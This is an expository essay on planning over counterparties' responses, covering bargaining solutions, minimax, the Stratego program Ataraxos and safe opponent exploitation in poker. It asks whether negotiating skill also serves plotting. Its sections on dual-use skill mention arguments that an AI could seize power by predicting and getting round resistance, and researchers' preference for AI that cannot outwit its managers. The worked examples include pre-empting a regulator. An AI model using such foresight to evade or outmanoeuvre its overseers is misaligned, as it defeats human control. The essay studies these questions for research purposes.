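# Planning over other agents' responses in bargaining and in power-seeking

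## Games, responses and lookahead

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Wage disputes, auctions and coups are games in this sense, as is chess. A planner in a game must predict how the other agents, its counterparties, will respond to each move it might make, and choose its move accordingly. A counterparty whose interests conflict with the planner's is an opponent. For example, a mediator in a wage dispute might foresee that the union will reject the employer's offer, and redraft the offer before the union sees it. The head of a company that is buying up its competitors might foresee that the regulator will object, and complete the purchases before the regulator can open a case. Both predict a response and change their own move because of it. It is not settled whether they use the same skill. If they do, training people or AI systems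 to negotiate well also trains them to plot well.

### Payoffs, options and equilibria

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is to one party. Suppose a firm and its union can share 100 (in thousands of pounds a week) while the plant runs. A contract that gives the workers 40 leaves the firm 60, and if both sides care only about money, those are their payoffs. A strategy specifies a move for every situation that may come up. For example, "accept 35 or more, otherwise strike" is a strategy, while "accept" is a single move. The outside option is what a party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a strike leaves the union with 30, from its strike fund and casual work, and the firm with 20, from selling off stock. The surplus is how much more the two get in total by agreeing than from their outside options, in this case 100 − (30 + 20) = 50. A negotiator can enlarge the surplus, for instance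 by finding a shift pattern that raises output (value creation), or take a larger share of it (value claiming).

A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given the strategies of the others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives these payoffs: 1 each if both swerve, 0 each if neither does, and, if only one swerves, 0.5 for that driver and 1.5 for the other. The best response is to swerve against a driver who will go straight, since 0.5 beats 0, and to go straight against one who will swerve, since 1.5 beats 1. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. If neither driver chooses at random, Chicken has two equilibria. One driver swerves in each, and each driver prefers the one in which the other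 swerves. Much hard bargaining has this form, with both sides wanting to avoid the worst outcome but disagreeing about who should give way.

Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The wage dispute is general-sum, because a strike makes both sides poorer. Zero-sum games are rarer. If two players have two options each, and only their rankings of the four outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of them. By their count, studies of pure conflict received 10–15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. So, at least up to 2020, a good part of the evidence on how machines foresee responses came from games in which no settlement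 was possible.

A game has imperfect information when some agents know things that others do not. Poker is the usual example. Another is a dispute in which only the union knows the size of its strike fund.

### Working back from the reply

Lookahead means choosing a move by working through the replies it may bring and one's own answers to them. Its simplest form is backward induction. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines this as starting with the last moves of the game, finding the best choice for the player making each one, taking those choices as given, and working back through the earlier moves. In a two-move version of the wage dispute, the firm's side offers the union one of three drafts, and the union accepts or strikes.

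| Draft: union's share | Union's payoff from a strike | Union's best reply | Firm ends with | Union ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | strike | 20 | 30 |
| 35 | 30 | accept | 65 | 35 |
| 55 | 30 | accept | 45 | 55 |

A firm that did not look ahead would send the draft of 25, which on paper leaves it 75. By working backwards, the firm sees that the union would do better by striking, which makes that draft worth only 20 to the firm, so it sends the draft of 35. A mediator who wants both sides to gain equally would use the same predictions and arithmetic but choose 55, which puts each side 25 above its outside option.

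The company and the regulator can be modelled the same way. If the company gives notice of its purchase, the regulator can block it (0 for the company, 4 for the regulator) or clear it (8 and 1). If the company buys first, the regulator can unwind the deal through years of litigation (−2 and 0) or leave it alone (8 and 1). The regulator would block the purchase if notified but leave it alone once finished, so the company buys first and gets 8 instead of 0. The method of calculation is the same as in the union's case, but the effect on the other party is different. Lookahead raised the union's payoff from 30 to at least 35, and it cut the regulator's from 4 to 1. The union could also have refused every draft and kept its 30, whereas the company's early move took away the regulator's option to block, which was worth 4 to it.

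Most real games are too long to work through to the end. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, describe what planners do instead. The planner draws a tree of possible moves and replies from the present position, puts an estimated value on each position where the tree stops, and carries the values back to the root. At each position the player whose turn it is takes the branch with the highest value to that player:

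value of a position = the largest, over the next positions within reach, of (payoff collected now + value of the next position)

A player who searches the game tree one move deep sees only the immediate effect of that move, and a player who searches to the end of the game is using backward induction. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose work Mirrokni and colleagues cite, found that chess players at every level thought in essentially this way. Stronger players were better at judging positions and deciding which branches to extend.

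Deeper search does not always make the result better for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5. If two players repeat the game a fixed number of times, each does best to defect in the last round, since nothing follows. If both know that, cooperating in the round before gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. As Dafoe and colleagues observe, cooperation unravels this way only if the players reason through enough layers of what the other knows, and players who reason less deeply can go on cooperating. Mirrokni and colleagues found that the effect of foresight varied across the markets and games they analysed. Two competing firms that looked two moves ahead produced 12.5 per cent more than short-sighted ones, which raised the total benefit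 to buyers and sellers by 5.5 per cent. In one class of resource-sharing games, the same extra move of foresight could make the joint result arbitrarily bad.

### The parts of foresight

So far, "foresight" has covered several things that a planner could have in different amounts. Separating them makes it easier to ask what bargaining and plotting share.

| Part | The mediator | The company |
|---|---|---|
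| Available actions | three drafts, and any new terms the mediator can think up | give notice, or buy first |
| Response model: an estimate of how the counterparty will act in each situation | the union strikes if it gets less than 30 | the regulator blocks a notice and tolerates a finished deal |
| Search | follow each draft to the union's reply | follow each route to the regulator's reply |
| Objective | an agreement with equal gains | control of the market |
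| Horizon: how far ahead the plan reaches | until the contract comes up for renewal | until nobody can undo the purchase |
| Ability to commit: binding oneself in advance, visibly to others | a signed contract | a purchase that is costly to reverse |

A limit on a planner's search depth can cause errors in its model of how others respond. A planner that searches two moves deep has to treat its counterparty as looking only one move ahead, because its search tree goes no deeper. Mirrokni and colleagues note that the counterparty may also search two moves deep, and then make a move the planner did not expect.

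When information is imperfect, a model of the other side's responses has to include probabilities. Suppose the firm does not know whether the union's outside option is 30 or, with a larger strike fund, 45. The union would accept the draft of 55 in either case, which leaves the firm 45. The draft of 35 leaves the firm 65 if the fund is small but causes a strike, worth 20 to the firm, if the fund is large. If the probability that the fund is small is *p*, the lower draft has an expected value of 20 + 45*p*, which is more than 45 only if *p* is above 5/9. The union therefore has a reason to make its fund look large whether or not it is.

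Commitment can change another player's best response in a way that prediction alone cannot. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player will defect even if both know everything about the game and each other. If one of them can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best response is to cooperate. In Chicken, if one driver can visibly commit to going straight, the other's best response is to swerve.

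### One skill or two

Dafoe and colleagues promote research on cooperation, but they warn that the skills it needs also serve coercion, by which they mean getting something from another party through threats or force. Knowing what a counterparty wants also shows where it is weak. Their most telling example is communication, because when interests partly conflict, each side has reason to misrepresent its position. An honest negotiator therefore has to learn which messages others take as honest and how to spot a lie, and a deceiver needs the same two abilities. Commitment makes both promises and threats credible, because "if you sign, I will pay" and "if you do not sign, I will ruin you" both fail unless the listener believes the speaker will follow through. Cooperation also relies on coercion, since a contract works because each party submits to punishment for breaking it.

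Others have repeated the point. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that understanding other agents makes it easier to manipulate them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, considers how the ability to reason about other minds could help language models to cooperate or to compete. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Foundation's course for newcomers, goes furthest and treats essentially every capability that gives influence over others as dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or harmful purposes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Dafoe helped to found the Foundation and Clifton worked there. All of these sources also reason from what each skill does, without measuring whether an agent that gains it for one purpose can use it for the other.

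Dafoe and colleagues do not claim that the overlap is complete. They suggest that cheap talk (messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs) may favour cooperation, because a listener who keeps losing by it can stop listening. They ask whether contracts that need everyone's consent also favour cooperation more than unilateral commitments do. They also expect that when everyone improves, gains in coercive skill cancel out, as they do between two chess players who train equally hard, while gains in cooperative skill add up. That argument depends on the gains being widely spread, so it offers little reassurance about a single planner far ahead of its counterparties.

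An opposing view is that settling and winning are different kinds of problem. A settlement needs consent, so the planner has to find something the counterparty prefers to its outside option. A planner trying to win needs to know only which replies could stop it. In a two-player zero-sum game it doesn't need a response model, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Communication is also useless in pure conflict, because each side does better to ignore any message the other wants to send. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that skill at zero-sum games is unlikely to be the best route to mutually beneficial outcomes. There may even be a trade-off between competitive and cooperative skill. A reader commenting on *Cooperative AI*, a forum post by a member of the Foundation's staff, guessed that the system best at building trust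 could not also be the best at lying, much as a character in a role-playing game has a limited number of points to divide among its skills.

The case is strongest for two parties in pure conflict, but plots are seldom that simple. The regulator above lets the purchase stand because a legal fight would leave both sides worse off, which makes the game general-sum, and most plotters need allies, with whom they must bargain. Methods have also carried over from one kind of game to the other. Dafoe and colleagues report that counterfactual regret minimisation, which came out of research on poker programs, later improved play in games of mixed interests. Skill could also transfer in only one direction, with practice at settling teaching a good deal about winning but little transfer the other way.

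Developers have to decide how skilled at cooperation to make AI systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe compared an AI that is superhuman at materials science but an amateur at cooperation with one that has the reverse strengths. He said some safety researchers prefer the first because it will not outwit the people who manage it, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as having held this view strongly. This preference makes most sense if social foresight is a single skill, used both to cooperate with people and to outwit them. Arguments that an AI system could seize power likewise assume that it can predict resistance and get round it. Dafoe himself bets on more cooperative skill, which he distinguishes from a cooperative disposition, since a skilled bargainer may not be nice.

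Training experiments could help decide between the views. An experimenter could train one planner only on games in which every gain needs the counterparty's consent, train a comparable planner on something unrelated, and then test both against opponents who try to stop them. If the planner trained on bargaining wins more often, its skill has carried over. The comparison is needed because a generally abler planner will do better at both tasks, so a link between its scores would not show a shared skill. Studies of people likewise have to control for general intelligence before they can conclude anything from negotiators who also manipulate well. Another experiment could damage one part of a planner at a time. If a false model of other agents' responses hurts the planner as much in a fight as in a negotiation, both tasks depend on that model. If it barely affects the planner in a fight, because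 the planner was already guarding against the worst reply, the tasks differ in the way the second view claims.

Such tests have to separate ability from inclination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and asks for research on how far developers can build up beneficial skills separately from harmful ones. A planner that never threatens anyone in a test may lack the skill or only the inclination, so a low score is evidence about skill only if the test rewards threats.

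## Searching for a settlement and searching for a way to win

The mediator in the wage dispute and the company that bought first did the same arithmetic with different aims. A smaller game shows how much the aim alone can affect the outcome. Party A can offer party B one of three deals. Deal X gives A 6 and B 4, written (6,4), deal Y gives (5,6), and deal Z gives (8,1). If they fail to agree, each gets an outside option worth 2. B accepts any deal that gives it at least 2 and refuses the rest.

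### Finding a deal

A planner that wants a settlement can proceed in four steps.

1. List the feasible deals. Here they are X, Y and Z. In a real negotiation someone may have to invent the best one first, like the shift pattern that raises output.
2. Drop every deal that leaves a party below its outside option. Z goes, because B would get 1 and can have 2 by refusing.
3. Keep the efficient deals, meaning those that no other deal improves on for one party without costing the other something. X and Y both stay, since A loses by moving from X to Y and B loses by moving back. A deal worth (4,5) would go, because Y gives both parties more.
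4. Choose among the remaining deals by a rule.

Only the last step settles who gets the better of the bargain. A prefers X, B prefers Y, and nothing in the first three steps favours either. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the rule that economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Write u1 and u2 for what a deal gives the two parties, and d1 and d2 for their outside options. Among the deals that leave neither party below its outside option, the rule selects the one with the largest value of

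(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

X scores (6 − 2)(4 − 2) = 8 and Y scores (5 − 2)(6 − 2) = 12, so the choice is Y. In the wage dispute, the product is largest when the union gets 55, which matches the draft the mediator reached by giving both sides equal gains. The rule needs its proviso about outside options because two losses multiply to a positive number. Without it, an outcome of (1, 0) would score (−1)(−2) = 2, higher than the 0 for walking away, even though it is worse for both parties.

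Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. The chosen deal should be efficient. If the two parties' positions mirror each other, they should gain equally. Measuring either party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, should not change the deal, and neither should removing a deal that was not chosen. He proved that only this rule meets all four conditions when the parties can also settle on a lottery between deals. Allowing lotteries does not change the result here, because no mixture of X, Y and Z scores as much as Y's 12. The condition about removing deals has drawn the most criticism. One could argue that a party has a weaker claim once its most favourable options disappear, even if nobody was going to choose them. Economists have proposed other rules, and several also lead to Y in this example. One makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, and that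 gain is 3 under Y but 2 under X.

The condition about units means the planner never has to decide whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. Doubling all of B's numbers doubles every product, so Y still has the largest.

### Finding a way to win

A zero-sum game has no surplus to divide, so a planner needs a different procedure. Minimax search uses the same kind of lookahead tree as before, but the opponent's payoff is now the planner's own score with the sign reversed. So the planner assumes that the opponent will take the branch with the lowest score whenever it moves, while the planner itself takes the branch with the highest. For a tree two moves deep, this comes to

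value of the position = the largest, over the planner's moves, of (the lowest score that any reply can bring about)

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The other wins a rook against almost every reply, but one reply costs the player a queen. With the common values of 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, the minimax values of the moves are 1 and −9, so a minimax planner takes the pawn. If the opponent had 30 replies and chose among them at random, the second move would gain about 4.5 on average. The planner gives up that higher average to guarantee the pawn. Once it has found the reply that loses the queen, it can also skip any replies it hasn't checked, a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning.

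In two-player zero-sum games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates sides (White and Black in chess, for example) will not lose on average to any opponent. Schmid limits his thesis to these games because, with more players, an equilibrium is harder to compute and no longer provides this guarantee.

### One tree, three objectives

Suppose A can now also pay 1, before making an offer, to cut B's outside option to 0, as a buyer might by taking over B's only other potential customer. B then accepts Z, because Z gives B 1, which is better than 0. A has six possible plans.

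| A's plan | B's reply | Result (A, B) | A's payoff | A's payoff minus B's | Nash product, measured from (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer X | accept | (6,4) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Offer Y | accept | (5,6) | 5 | −1 | 12 |
| Offer Z | refuse | (2,2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut, then offer X | accept | (5,4) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cut, then offer Y | accept | (4,6) | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Cut, then offer Z | accept | (7,1) | 7 | 6 | none, as B falls below 2 |

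A planner that maximises the Nash product offers Y. A planner that maximises its own payoff makes the cut and offers Z, and so does a planner that maximises its lead over B. B ends with 6 under the first planner and 1 under the other two, and the total for both parties falls from 11 to 8. All three planners considered the same moves and expected the same replies, so a test of only how well they predict B's behaviour would find no difference between them.

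A selfish planner does not always make the cut. If the cut were unavailable, it would offer X, a hard bargain that still gives B 2 more than refusing would. If making the cut reduces A's payoff by *c*, the cut followed by Z gives A 8 − *c*, which beats the 6 from X only if *c* is below 2. A rivalrous planner, which cares about its lead over B, compares 7 − *c* with the lead of 2 it gets from X, so it makes the cut whenever *c* is below 5. When *c* is 3, the selfish planner offers X and the rivalrous one still cuts, although it ends with 5 when it could have had 6. An observer who can vary *c* can therefore tell greed from rivalry, which is not possible in the original game.

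The Nash column measures gains from the outside options as they were before A acted. If a planner instead measured gains from the outside options after its own cut, it could in many games win a bigger share by first making refusal worse for B, which is how threats work.

### Consent, candour and the worst reply

When A searches for a settlement, it treats B's consent as a constraint and looks for the best deal that B would accept given its outside option. When A searches for a way to win, it treats B's refusal as an obstacle to the payoff of 8, and B's outside option as something its own moves can change. B agrees in both cases, since after the cut Z is the best option it has left. Either search can therefore produce an agreement that both parties signed freely, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what B could have done before A's first move.

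The other side also behaves differently towards the two planners. Suppose A has thought of X and Z but not of Y. B gains 2 if A offers Y instead of X, so B has good reason to mention Y to a planner using the Nash rule, which will take up the suggestion. A selfish planner would still choose X after hearing about Y, so B has less reason to be frank with it and does better to claim an outside option of 5. If A believes this, it expects B to refuse X, and Y becomes its best offer. B should be more guarded still if A might make the cut, because A has to know who B's other customer is before it can buy that customer out. Against a zero-sum opponent, A could learn only from the opponent's moves.

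Assuming that the other side will always give the most harmful reply works well in chess but badly here. If A assumed this about B, it would expect B to refuse everything. Every offer would then be worth 2 to A, and every plan that starts with the cut would be worth 1, so A would see no point in talking. But B would lose 2 by refusing X, and few counterparties will give up that much just to do harm. A negotiator is better off estimating which replies are likely.

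Caution would be right if B really were a rival that cared only about its lead over A. B would turn down X, which puts A ahead by 2, and accept Y, which puts B ahead by 1. If A also cared only about its lead, it would make the cut and offer Z, B would refuse, and they would finish at (1,0), with A ahead by 1 and both poorer than if they had walked away at the start. The payoffs in the example are general-sum, but two parties that care only about the difference between their payoffs are playing a zero-sum game.

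### One method for opponents and teammates

In the worked example, changing the planner's objective left the rest of it unchanged. Game-playing programs can be used to check whether this also holds on a large scale. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program for the board wargame Stratego. The team's expanded paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Nature, September 2026), applies the same techniques to three other games, one of them purely cooperative.

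In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. Plain minimax search fails here because the planner does not know which position it is in. Its moves also reveal information. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, the opponent learns to avoid every piece that attacks. Good play therefore must be partly random. Schmid notes that a game with no hidden information always has an optimal strategy that involves no randomness, while games of imperfect information often do not.

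Ataraxos uses a neural network, called a policy–value network, to propose moves and estimate the chances of winning, losing and drawing. The network learned from scratch by playing 163 million games against itself. Sokota and colleagues then trained a belief network to predict an opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. They trained it on games that the finished player had played against itself, where they knew the true type of every piece.

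The program combines the two networks when it searches. Before each move, it draws plausible sets of hidden pieces from the belief network and tries every legal move against them. It plays on to a depth of 40 moves, with the policy network moving for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then adjusts its probabilities and draws its actual move from the new ones:

new probability of a move ∝ e^(*v*/0.022) × (old probability)^0.91 × (baseline probability)^0.09

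Here *v* is the move's estimated result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the baseline is the probability of picking that move by choosing a random piece and then one of its moves at random. If two moves start out equally likely and one's *v* is 0.02 higher, their probabilities change from 50 per cent each to about 71 and 29 per cent. A minimax planner would take the better move every time, and its opponent could learn to expect it.

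The same network plays both sides in these trial games, so Ataraxos models its opponent as a copy of itself. That model is wrong about people, and the old-probability term limits how much the error hurts its play. Sokota and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. The policy network rated 2095 without search and 2218 with the full search. When they removed the old-probability term and let the search follow its estimates freely, the rating fell to 1733, far below the level without search. They attribute the drop to the search fitting quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. The quality of the beliefs mattered less, since the search still rated 2148 with a belief model that assumes the opponent moves at random.

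Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The program won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeatedly exploit any weakness he found. This makes the result more convincing than a few casual games, though it covers only one opponent. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against it. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from Google DeepMind that did not reach the top human level, cost at least $3 million. The method also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage Stratego, a quicker version with eight pieces a side.

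Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all the players share one score, up to a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so that only the others can see them, and may spend a turn giving a teammate a limited hint. The belief network infers a player's own cards from what teammates do and choose to reveal, whereas in Stratego it inferred what an opponent was hiding. Ataraxos set new records with two, three, four and five players. In five-player games, it reached the perfect score 27 per cent of the time without search and 58 per cent of the time when all five players searched. Search of this kind therefore helps a planner to cooperate with teammates as well as to beat opponents.

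In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, two "peasants" play as a team against a "landlord" and can coordinate only through the cards they play. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.2 points a deal, averaged over the two roles. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search helped the peasants most, by improving their coordination, but their results only partly support this. Against PerfectDou, search added about 0.04 points for the peasants and 0.05 for the landlord, both close to the margin of error.

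These results show that one method can produce strong planners for both pure conflict and pure cooperation, but they do not show that one planner can do both. Sokota and colleagues trained new networks and chose new training and search settings for each game. Even within Stratego, they used one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, because they regarded the two tasks as unrelated. They do not report testing whether training on Hanabi improves play at Stratego, or the reverse.

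None of the four games includes negotiation. No player can propose a division that another may refuse, and players on the same side have the same score. A and B, by contrast, want different deals but need each other's agreement. The Hanabi teammates were also copies of one program, so they shared all its habits, and a negotiator can seldom count on that. Sokota and colleagues list negotiation among the settings where information is hidden, and Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, mentions that the system could be adapted to business negotiations. But the team says the method suits problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Theirs worked through millions of Stratego positions a second because the rules fix what every move does, and nobody has a simulator like that for how a union will react to a pay offer.

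## Exploiting an opponent's weaknesses or playing safe

Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer during their 20 games. A planner that plays every opponent the same way can be very hard to beat, but it gains less than it could from an opponent who keeps making the same mistake. To gain more, it must rely on a response model of that opponent, which is risky because the model may be wrong.

### Building the model

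The simplest way to build a response model is to count how often the opponent takes each action in each situation. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) does this for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

1. Record the opponent playing a large number of hands.
2. Put similar situations into groups, because the game has about 9 × 10^17 states and most of them will never come up twice.
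3. For each group, work out how often the opponent folded, called or raised. If it called in 60 of 100 decisions, the model calls with probability 0.6.
4. Where the opponent has never had to act, assume that it calls.

They typically used 5 million hands. The records were most useful when the opponent had played against a program that called and raised at random, because this drew the opponent into many kinds of situations.

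With less data, a planner can begin from a prior, an estimate made before seeing any play. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a standard method that treats the prior as imaginary observations. In rock-paper-scissors, a planner might start as if it had already seen each move 10 times. If it then sees 30 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors in 50 rounds, its totals are 40, 20 and 20. The opponent played rock 60 per cent of the time, but the planner estimates 50 per cent, because the prior limits how much a short record can change its estimate.

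Hidden information makes it harder to model an opponent by counting their past moves. A poker player who folds does not see the opponent's cards, so they cannot tell whether a big bet was made with a king or was a bluff with a jack. Ganzfried and Sun give an exact method for updating the opponent model in one class of games where the opponent's cards stay hidden.

They also list ways a model can be wrong. The sample may be too small, or the opponent may have changed its play, perhaps after faking a style to set a trap. Small errors do little damage, and the serious losses come from opponents who behave quite differently from the model. For example, if every probability in the model is within 0.02 of the truth, the planner's estimate of what a strategy earns per round of rock-paper-scissors is off by at most 0.06 (0.02 times three moves times a maximum payoff of 1).

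### Gain and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game, *v*, is what a player earns on average when both sides play equilibrium strategies. Write u(s, t) for the average payoff of strategy *s* against the opponent's strategy *t*. Then

gain of s against t = u(s, t) − v

exploitability of s = v − (the lowest u(s, t) that any opponent strategy t can bring about)

The best response to *t* has the largest gain against it, and an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

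In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time, and *v* is 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so always playing paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock scores 0, and always playing scissors scores −0.25. Always playing paper is the best response, while the equilibrium strategy scores 0 against this opponent, as it does against every other. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who switches to always playing scissors wins every round. If the chance of that switch is above one in five, the average score from always playing paper is negative.

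A planner can compromise by playing paper with probability *w* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This gains 0.25*w* and risks losing *w*. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) treats such mixtures as a baseline to improve on, and better strategies exist in rock-paper-scissors.

| Strategy | Gain against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
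| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mixture with *w* = 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two thirds | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The last two strategies carry the same risk, but the last one gains twice as much. It never plays scissors, its worst move against this opponent, and it keeps its full share of rock, which beats the scissors that an opponent would play to punish paper.

### Hedging against a wrong model

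The restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds strategies of this better kind.

1. Take the response model and choose a number *p* between 0 and 1 for how far to trust it.
2. Set up a modified game that starts with a hidden draw. With probability *p* the opponent must follow the model for that hand. Otherwise it can play however it likes.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game. The planner's half of it is the restricted Nash response.
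4. Repeat for several values of *p*, work out the exploitability of each result, and keep one whose risk is acceptable.

Setting *p* to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives the best response. Against the rock-heavy opponent, the method returns the equilibrium strategy when *p* is below 2/3, because the opponent can then offset its extra rocks in its free hands. It returns the last strategy in the table when *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when *p* is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model.

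They tested the method on seven poker programs and an approximate equilibrium player. The results below are for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, and are measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
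| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The best response won a lot from its target and lost to every other program. The restricted response gave up about three quarters of those winnings, but it still earned six times as much from A60 as equilibrium play did, and it never lost heavily. In another test, a program that chose during play among four counter-strategies built for known opponents faced two programs it had no models of. It beat them by more than the equilibrium player did when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses. Restricted responses seem to exploit weaknesses that many players share.

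Two years later, Johanson and Bowling found that the method works poorly when data are scarce. As they raised *p*, the restricted response kept improving against their model of an aggressive opponent called Orange, but eventually did worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the planner easier to exploit and less profitable. Records of Orange playing itself were useless because they left too much of the game unobserved.

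A single number, *p*, sets the level of trust in the whole model, even though some parts rest on thousands of observations and others on none. The data-biased response instead sets the trust separately for each situation.

1. Count the number of times, *n*, that the opponent has acted in the situation.
2. Set the trust to zero if *n* is zero, and let it rise with *n* up to a chosen maximum. In one version, trust = maximum × *n*/10 until *n* reaches 10, and then stays at the maximum.
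3. Set up a modified game in which, at each situation, the opponent must follow the model with that probability and is otherwise free.
4. Compute an equilibrium of this game and play the planner's half of it.

Where there are no observations, the planner assumes the opponent will make the most damaging response, rather than assuming that the opponent calls. With this change, its results against Orange no longer got worse as the trust went up. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, it gained very little but took on little extra risk. It could also learn something from records of Orange playing itself.

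### Staking only what the opponent has given away

Both methods accept some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the value of the game at risk, but they disproved this in 2015. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the idea behind safe exploitation, which is to track how much the opponent has given away by mistake and risk no more than that.

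1. Open the account at *k* = 0.
2. Before each round, compute the best response to the current model and its exploitability.
3. If the exploitability is no more than *k*, play the best response. Otherwise play an equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, add to *k* the average payoff of the strategy just played against the opponent's observed move, minus *v*. If parts of the opponent's strategy remain unseen, assume they were as damaging as possible.
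5. Update the model and repeat.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, a blank, that loses to the other three. The equilibrium strategy is still to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. If the opponent plays the blank once, the equilibrium strategy earns 1 that round and *k* rises to 1. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so the planner can now safely play paper for a round. If the opponent answers with scissors, *k* returns to zero, and the planner's winnings over the two rounds total zero. Over a whole match, the planner averages at least the value of the game against any opponent.

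In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the account never grows, because the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against every move, even against an opponent who always plays rock. A planner that wins a few rounds while playing at random has been lucky, and the method does not let it stake those winnings. Only a planner willing to risk a loss can earn the 0.25 a round available from the rock-heavy opponent.

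The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to start from an approximate one, and guarantee that the planner will do no worse than that starting strategy's worst case. Gathering information can also lower the planner's payoff, since it may have to play oddly to see how the opponent reacts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) limits this loss by requiring every strategy the planner uses, including its probes, to keep its worst-case payoff above a fixed minimum.

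### Tests from 2026

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe a program that relies on its model of the opponent only as far as the evidence supports it. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action, with a margin of error that stays valid however often the program checks it. It counts a habit as a weakness only if the whole margin lies well away from equilibrium play, and then models the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It computes restricted responses at increasing values of *p*. Before using any of them, it searches the entire game for the opponent's most damaging reply, and rejects the strategy if the loss would exceed a set limit.

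They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, in 800-hand matches against 24 scripted opponents. With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program gained 0.209 chips a hand towards the end of a match, and none of its strategies could lose more than 0.150. A rival method, which kept to equilibrium play until test bets had proved that exploiting a weakness was profitable, gained 0.034. A player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169, more than five times as much as the program.

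A simpler program that played a best response half the time gained slightly more, 0.227, but one of its strategies could have lost 2.04 chips a hand. A data-biased response with *p* fixed at 0.5 came close to the new method on both measures, with a gain of 0.193 and a worst-case loss of 0.143. Most of the benefit therefore came from the older way of hedging, and the new method adds a check before each strategy goes into play. That check matters most against an opponent who sets a trap. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand to an opponent that faked a weakness and then switched to the most damaging replies, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25.

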